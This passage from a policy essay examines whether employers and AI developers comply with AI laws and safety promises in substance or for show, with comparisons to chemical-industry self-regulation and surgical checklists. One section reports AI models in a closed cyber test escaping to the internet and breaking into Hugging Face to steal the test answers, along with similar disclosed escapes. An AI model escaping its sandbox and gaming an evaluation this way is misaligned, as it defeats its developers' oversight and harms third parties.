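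Some employers may have changed how they hire without publishing anything. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law, although the city had not yet taken action against anyone.

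The published audits may give too favorable a picture of the tools on the market. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a reason not to publish, because an applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

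Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose another 40 people in the earlier example applied without giving their sex. If all 40 were women and none got through, the women's impact ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits and found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. This is a worst case, not an estimate, but the audits give no way to rule it out.

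### Who checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

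The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had taken the companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so neither review covered employers that had not published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department could. Employers may face closer scrutiny anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department, which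 has a new commissioner and more money and staff, will be more aggressive in its enforcement generally.

The department accepted almost every audit it reviewed, much as Edelman's judges accepted company procedures, though a shortage of staff could explain this just as well. But most of New York's employers published nothing, while Edelman's employers had adopted procedures that anyone could see. This is probably because a grievance procedure helped an employer in court, whereas a published audit could be used against it. If so, organizations would be more likely to comply for show when doing so carries no legal risk.

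### How company practice became law

California legislators first tried to make AI developers do more than they were already doing. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53.

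SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A developer can therefore fully comply with the law even if its framework is weak.

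New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but gives little detail on how to do so. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others, supplies the details. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Edelman found that courts gradually came to accept companies' own practices as compliance. The EU planned something similar from the start, but had outside experts write the practices down.

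The table compares these measures with the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments.

| Measure | What developers must do | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
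| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in New York's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice, backed by enforcement powers since August 2026 | Keep a safety framework, have outsiders evaluate models in most cases, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office | None for leaving the code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
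| White House Accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | The outside auditors | None, since the commitments are voluntary |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. Legislators also dropped the audit requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in its own law, SB 315. None of the newer state bills requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

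Lawmakers had good reasons to start with what companies already did. Developers know the most about their own models, and a law based on the leading companies' practices requires little change from them while forcing the others to catch up. But bills that the companies could accept were also more likely to pass, so we can infer from their passage what companies would tolerate, and very little about whether the required practices prevent harm.

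The similarity between the laws is weak evidence too, because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California report. This is normative pressure among lawmakers' advisers. If the same ten experts advise three governments and all three require safety frameworks, the requirements are not independent, because they reflect one group's judgement.

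### What California has learned so far

California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can draw on. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices for now, but requires them to disclose what they do and gives the state ways to check.

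The law's first big test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in a closed environment with no internet access. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

OpenAI disclosed this itself. At an August hearing, an Office of Emergency Services official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and these did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

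Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the OpenAI incident arguably fell outside the law. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to cause it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They point out that officials might need a full report to find out whether an incident meets all these conditions, but the developer has to send one only if it does.

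The public may learn little even from reports that developers have to file. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials can share them with the governor and legislature, but CalMatters (2025) reports that those copies may be redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how a model broke into a computer system could help others do the same. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from using the reports to check whether the frameworks work.

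Employees who know about a problem could fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to get better at assessing what companies tell it. Few people have the skills for this, and they often change employers. By the time their report came out, one contributor had joined the Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group had joined OpenAI. Regulators need people who understand the technology, so these moves are hard to avoid, but they make the state and the companies more likely to agree on what a good framework looks like.

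The Hugging Face incident has increased support for stricter rules, including from OpenAI. In September, Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Another California law, SB 813, creates state-approved auditors that developers can choose to hire. If someone sues over harm caused by a developer's AI, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. Judges will then face the choice Edelman studied. They can ask what the auditor examined and found, or treat the existence of an audit as a sign that the developer was careful.

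### The White House Accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence." Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

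The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. Starting early makes some sense because finding an auditor takes time. But a company can meet the December deadline with a signed contract and a list of team members, whatever the auditor later examines. The standards will matter much more than the deadline. If they only require a company to have certain controls, the auditors could confirm that the controls exist without testing whether they stop a dangerous model from escaping.

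The accord is voluntary, like the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, but the companies had reasons not to refuse. The federal government buys their products and can restrict their sales. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar people who aren't US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS. Companies may therefore take its requests nearly as seriously as a law. But they may stop doing so when the government changes or loses interest, because no court can enforce the accord.

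### Whether more rules mean less control

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that more AI regulation can leave organizations with less control over their AI. Suppose a bank manager can switch off a faulty lending model in an afternoon. In response to new rules, the bank adds an ethics committee, a compliance review and a data governance office, which make it look better governed. When the model fails again, four departments have to agree before anyone can switch it off, and that takes three weeks.

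This goes further than decoupling, because the new committees make the bank's work worse instead of leaving it unchanged. Frimpong proposes four ways this could happen: authority becomes scattered across departments, the bank puts its effort into structures outsiders can see, it hands control to its suppliers, and it becomes slow to act.

Frimpong presents the idea as a hypothesis for others to test and offers no measurements. The paper argues against assuming that regulation brings control, not against regulation itself. One of its propositions is that visible structures grow faster than actual control. This could be true even if control was improving, so evidence for it would not show an inversion. To show one, researchers would have to find that control had fallen, for example by timing how long the same banks took to shut off faulty models before and after a new rule. Comparing different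 banks would not be enough, because those with the most complicated AI probably have more committees and slower decisions regardless of the law.

The evidence is mixed. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools and can't examine how the tools were built. That fits Frimpong's point about being accountable for a system without controlling it. But the law did not take control away from employers, who had no more of it before. Ahlawat and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis. The ethics staff they interviewed gained influence from legal requirements, so at least some rules seem to give authority to people who would otherwise lack it.

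SB 53 makes a developer's own safety promises legally enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework risked only criticism, unless it had misled customers or investors. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the largest developers this is a small sum, but a lawsuit would also bring publicity and force the company to explain itself.

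However, a developer has to keep a promise only while it remains in its framework, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. It had also published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably would not count as breaking the SB 53 framework. Penalties also give every developer's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from the document that the attorney general can enforce.

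The duty may not last either. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and wants Congress to override them. In the meantime, the largest developers will probably fall under both the California and Illinois laws, so auditors working under the Illinois law could show whether these companies follow the practices they describe in their California frameworks.

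## Whether AI companies do what they have promised

Until California's law took effect in 2026, most of AI companies' safety promises were voluntary, and no regulator checked whether the companies kept them. Academics and non-profits have tried to check, mainly by comparing the promises with what the companies publish about their own work. This comparison can't distinguish a company with a policy-practice gap, such as one that promised to protect its models from theft and then did nothing, from a company that protected its models but published nothing about it.

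### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and publish what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

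In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company covered its AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

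The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks automatically |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
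| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk they had promised to |
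| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last average depends on Palantir's score. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives an average of 17%, and their introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero. But their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

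Some of the low scores mean little because several signatories mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. OpenAI says it has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, four months before it signed. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so they could not tell how much the signers would have done without the promise.

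### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. This resembles Tolbert and Zucker's account of American cities, in which early adopters had a practical need and later ones wanted to look legitimate. Late signatories that mainly wanted to be on the list would have less reason to do what they promised.

But the two groups signed only two months apart, while expectations of American cities changed over decades. The order may just reflect whom the White House approached first. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Six of its seven members were leading developers of general-purpose models, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was a small startup that scored 37%, below the September average. Microsoft had hired much of its staff in March 2024,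 though, so it may have had few people left to keep its promises. A company's size matters less than what it makes, since Apple and Nvidia are far larger than Anthropic and scored much lower.

The scores for individual commitments give the legitimacy explanation somewhat more support. On publishing reports, the July group averaged 76% and the September group 61%, a modest difference. On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the averages were 71% and 6%. Any company that sells AI can pay for reports of flaws, so the September companies can't easily say that the promise didn't apply to them. Paying for these reports also exposes a company to bad news, unlike publishing its own report. Still, many of these companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may report flaws directly without a reward.

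### What companies did about outside findings

Researchers can also check what companies do when outsiders find a problem. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluations of leading models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 1,120 separate findings, many of which gave companies nothing to fix.

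Casper and colleagues kept 211 findings that reported a bad result for a named model or developer and described a hazard that the developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a company response to each of the 179. They counted only specific and proportionate responses, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on who could use the model. The company also had to describe the response publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

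This definition is demanding. Suppose a university team shows that a chatbot will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen if the user asks in verse. The company retrains its filter the next week and announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning the team. Casper and colleagues would count this as no response. They would also count it as no response if the company had already found the problem itself, or if it replaced the model a month later with one that didn't have the problem. Companies have reasons not to credit outsiders, since doing so confirms that the flaw was real and may help someone suing them.

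Casper and colleagues conclude only that public evidence of companies responding consistently is limited, which is a fair reading of their numbers. The 154 cases can't all be counted as broken promises, because a company that promises to manage severe risks doesn't usually promise to answer every outside researcher in public.

Governments did little with the findings either. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one case led to binding action. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires observable conduct, a body that can demand justification, and consequences for failure. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated the developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, though this is one analyst's view. When a company ignores a finding, there is usually no body that can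 demand an explanation.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

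The table shows the overall grade and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D | Yes |
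| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

The framework grade covers what a company has promised, and the risk assessment grade covers the testing it has done. For the five companies with a published framework (the top four and xAI), the two grades are never more than one step apart. If some of these companies had written frameworks purely for show, their testing grades should have been much worse than their framework grades. But the experts based both grades largely on what companies disclosed, so an open company would tend to do well in both.

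The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or their answers may have given the experts more to reward. xAI had answered in earlier editions but not this time, and its score fell from 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 out of 4.3. The experts had other complaints about xAI, including "gaping holes" in its testing, so not answering probably explains only part of the fall.

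The institute says in a summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It uses companies' wish for legitimacy to improve their conduct, much as Anthropic hoped to do with its safety policy. A company can raise its grade partly by publishing more about what it already does, and answering the institute's own survey is one of the 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

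### Promises withdrawn before they came due

The experts were most critical of companies that had weakened their promises. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger levels. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

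Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges entirely, while OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs depend on competitors. Nong said Anthropic would now only consider pausing if its competitors did the same. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models when it has a clear lead.

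A company can avoid breaking a promise by weakening it before it comes due. Researchers who compare its conduct only with its current policy will then find a smaller gap between the two, even though the company hasn't changed what it does, so they need to compare its conduct with the original promise as well. The index grades don't capture the retreat from earlier promises well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored slightly higher in summer 2026 than a year earlier, although the indicators and the panel had also changed.

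### What secrecy can excuse

All three studies can mistake undisclosed action for inaction. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Companies rarely publish how well they protect their model weights, and describing their defences in detail would help thieves. Because so little is published, the institute didn't try to grade this protection. Wang and colleagues did, and it received their lowest average score, which is also their least reliable.

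The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others without publishing the results.

But the need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for not publishing security practices than it might seem. Wang and colleagues asked three questions about the security of model weights, and for each one, at least one company had published enough to earn a point. A company can disclose, for example, that it has a programme for detecting disloyal employees without revealing how to evade it.

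Some promises also require companies to publish information, so a company that stays silent breaks them. The 16 White House signatories agreed to report publicly on their models, including their safety evaluations, but by the end of 2024 only five had published any safety evaluations for their main model. Some of the other eleven may have had nothing to report, because the promise covered only models more powerful than earlier ones. Any that did have something to report broke the promise, even if they tested their models privately.

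Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, notes that a company that acknowledges a risk hasn't necessarily done anything effective about it. The study also warns that its reliance on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) cites Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written research with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that companies have often not put safeguards in place for models they use internally. Outsiders who judge a company by its public products would miss this.

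### Promises that changed what companies did

In other cases, a promise seems to have changed a company's behaviour. Many frameworks appeared around the Seoul pledge's deadline, which suggests the pledge had an effect, but writing a document is one of the easier things a company can promise.

Anthropic kept a more demanding promise when it first applied its third safety level. Its policy required stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, although it had not established that the model could. Anthropic might have added its filters anyway, but the policy required it to decide before the release. In the same month, however, it narrowed that level's security standard, changing that part of the promise to fit its conduct.

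The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, gave up a contract to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that had adopted those limits only for appearances would probably have dropped them. But the limits are narrow. When journalists asked about a reported link between Claude and a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic can't be sure that a customer respects its limits if it can't see how the customer uses its models.

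Companies also take safety measures they had not promised. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models in 2026. A study that looks only at promises would not count these slowdowns.

### Telling silence from neglect

For some of the 154 findings without a public response, researchers could easily repeat the original test on the company's current model. If the model still fails, the company has not quietly fixed the problem. If it passes, the company may have fixed the problem or may have replaced the model for other reasons, but either way its users no longer face that hazard. These retests would take little work compared with the original research and would resolve many of the ambiguous cases.

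Retesting can't reveal how well a company protects its model weights or what it does with unreleased models. Someone has to look inside the company to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders currently have no reliable way to check leading developers' safety and security claims. One partial precedent is METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, and recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish detailed reports at least every three months. If a developer can hold back bad findings, the public may learn only that a review took place.

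Security assessments need to be reported differently, because publishing the details could do harm. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body. The public would get a shorter statement of what the assessors examined, what they concluded and what they could not establish. Readers could then learn that a company controls access to its model weights, but not how it does so.

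Inspectors have to be independent for this to work. Some developers pay their outside testers, and the Future of Life Institute's experts thought this limited the testers' independence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts, as well as doubts about the science of testing. The same questions will apply to the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord. The promises also need to be precise enough to check. An inspector can establish whether a company ran a particular test before a release, but not whether it "takes safety seriously". Cotra points out that companies don't usually make structured claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute.

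Information from sources a company doesn't control would help too. *Unmitigated?* suggests collecting incident reports and enforcement actions. If a company says it monitors its models closely but regularly learns of incidents from outsiders, its monitoring is probably worse than it claims. Few reported incidents would be weaker evidence of good practice, because a company that doesn't look for problems will also report few.

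A company's response to a request for confidential inspection may reveal more than its public silence, because the fear of helping thieves or competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse an inspector who will keep its secrets. One refusal still proves little, though a company that turned away every qualified inspector would be much harder to defend. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. But METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated later that month.

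## What copied safety practices achieved in older industries

An inspector with full access to an AI company could find out whether it carries out its safety practices, but not how many catastrophes they have prevented. The effects of safety practices are easier to measure in older industries. American factories have reported their toxic emissions every year since 1987, and hospitals record which patients die after surgery. Researchers could therefore check whether harm fell when chemical companies and hospitals adopted common safety practices.

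### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

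The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much and how, and using less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed its own progress. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

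King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, largely because few companies joined or left. They advise caution about claiming the programme did harm, but are more confident that it didn't speed up improvement.

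The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. A member that looked only at its own falling emissions could easily have credited Responsible Care.

Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the individual plant. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure forces a Dow plant in New Jersey to clean up. Dow then has more reason to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing has changed in Louisiana.

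With this method and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't use what it learned at a plant in New Jersey to reduce pollution at one in Louisiana. If companies do this, the method would tend to make the programme look better than it was, so this is unlikely to explain the estimated increase.

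### Fewer accidents but more pollution

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care made plants safer. They used official records of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants (1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12), but companies with dangerous plants had more reason to join.

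Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore relied on pollution law, which already required companies that released a lot of certain hazardous air pollutants to cut them. The programme's pollution code cost these companies little extra, so they joined more often. The equipment for cutting these pollutants does little to prevent explosions or falls, so if these companies also had fewer accidents than otherwise similar ones, the programme was probably the reason. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69% of those that would otherwise have happened.

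The size of that estimate is doubtful. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. The same method gives a larger reduction, 5.75, for accidents closely related to the programme's codes, even though these are only some of all accidents. When the two economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still be nearly a third of the accidents members would otherwise have had.

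Responsible Care could have both effects because companies had more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and a company can prevent many accidents cheaply by making managers pay attention. The programme did this by requiring safety audits and a chief executive's signature on the results, and chief executives from leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. Workers also wanted safe plants for their own sake. Reducing pollution meant buying equipment or redesigning production, and companies often gained nothing from it because the law didn't limit many of the chemicals involved.

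That explains why members didn't cut pollution faster, but not why they polluted more. King and Lenox suggest that membership made companies look alike, which relieved the pressure on the worst of them. Barnett and King found some support for this in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. An accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less after the industry set up its programme. The programme seems to have restored the industry's legitimacy whether or not a given member had become cleaner.

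Critics wanted outsiders to check the members, and from 2005 the association required independent certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

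By then, certification may have had little left to add. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 2002, down from 87% in the late 1980s. Certifiers also examined how a company managed its environmental work, and it could pass without reducing its emissions.

### Hospitals that adapted a practice and hospitals that copied it

Total quality management left its adopters more room to adapt it. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied its spread through more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters fitted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, the researchers had predicted that hospitals that conformed more closely would be less efficient, and the results supported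 their theory.

Tolbert and Zucker's study of American cities showed only who adopted a practice and when. The hospital study showed that conformity can have drawbacks. It may also help explain why Staw and Epstein found no clear profit gain at companies that used total quality management, since their average would have combined companies that adapted the methods with companies that copied them.

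The hospitals weren't assigned to their groups at random, though. Those with the most waste to remove may have started first, and so would have gained more from any version. Greater efficiency also doesn't imply greater safety, because a hospital can cut its costs without making patients safer.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist started with better evidence than most copied safety practices. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud, including confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. In a pilot at eight hospitals around the world, published in 2009, deaths in hospital fell by nearly half after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were soon using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

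In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The table shows their results beside the pilot's.

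| Outcome | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, pilot | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario, all patients | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Deaths, Ontario, patients who stayed in hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% |
| Complications, pilot | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

None of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant. The province's low death rate, which reflects how many of its operations were day surgery, doesn't explain this result. Patients who stayed in hospital died about as often as those in the pilot, and their death rate hardly fell either. The checklist may still have had a small benefit. The margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, and if the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, the checklist prevented roughly 60 deaths every three months.

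Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard, an authority on patient safety, thought that implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and only the patients in those operations were less likely to die than patients had been before. Urbach and colleagues think much of this difference in deaths arose because staff skipped items in the riskiest operations. Ontario had a policy-practice gap, hidden by its own statistics, if its hospitals were ticking boxes without doing the checks, and a means-ends gap if they were doing them.

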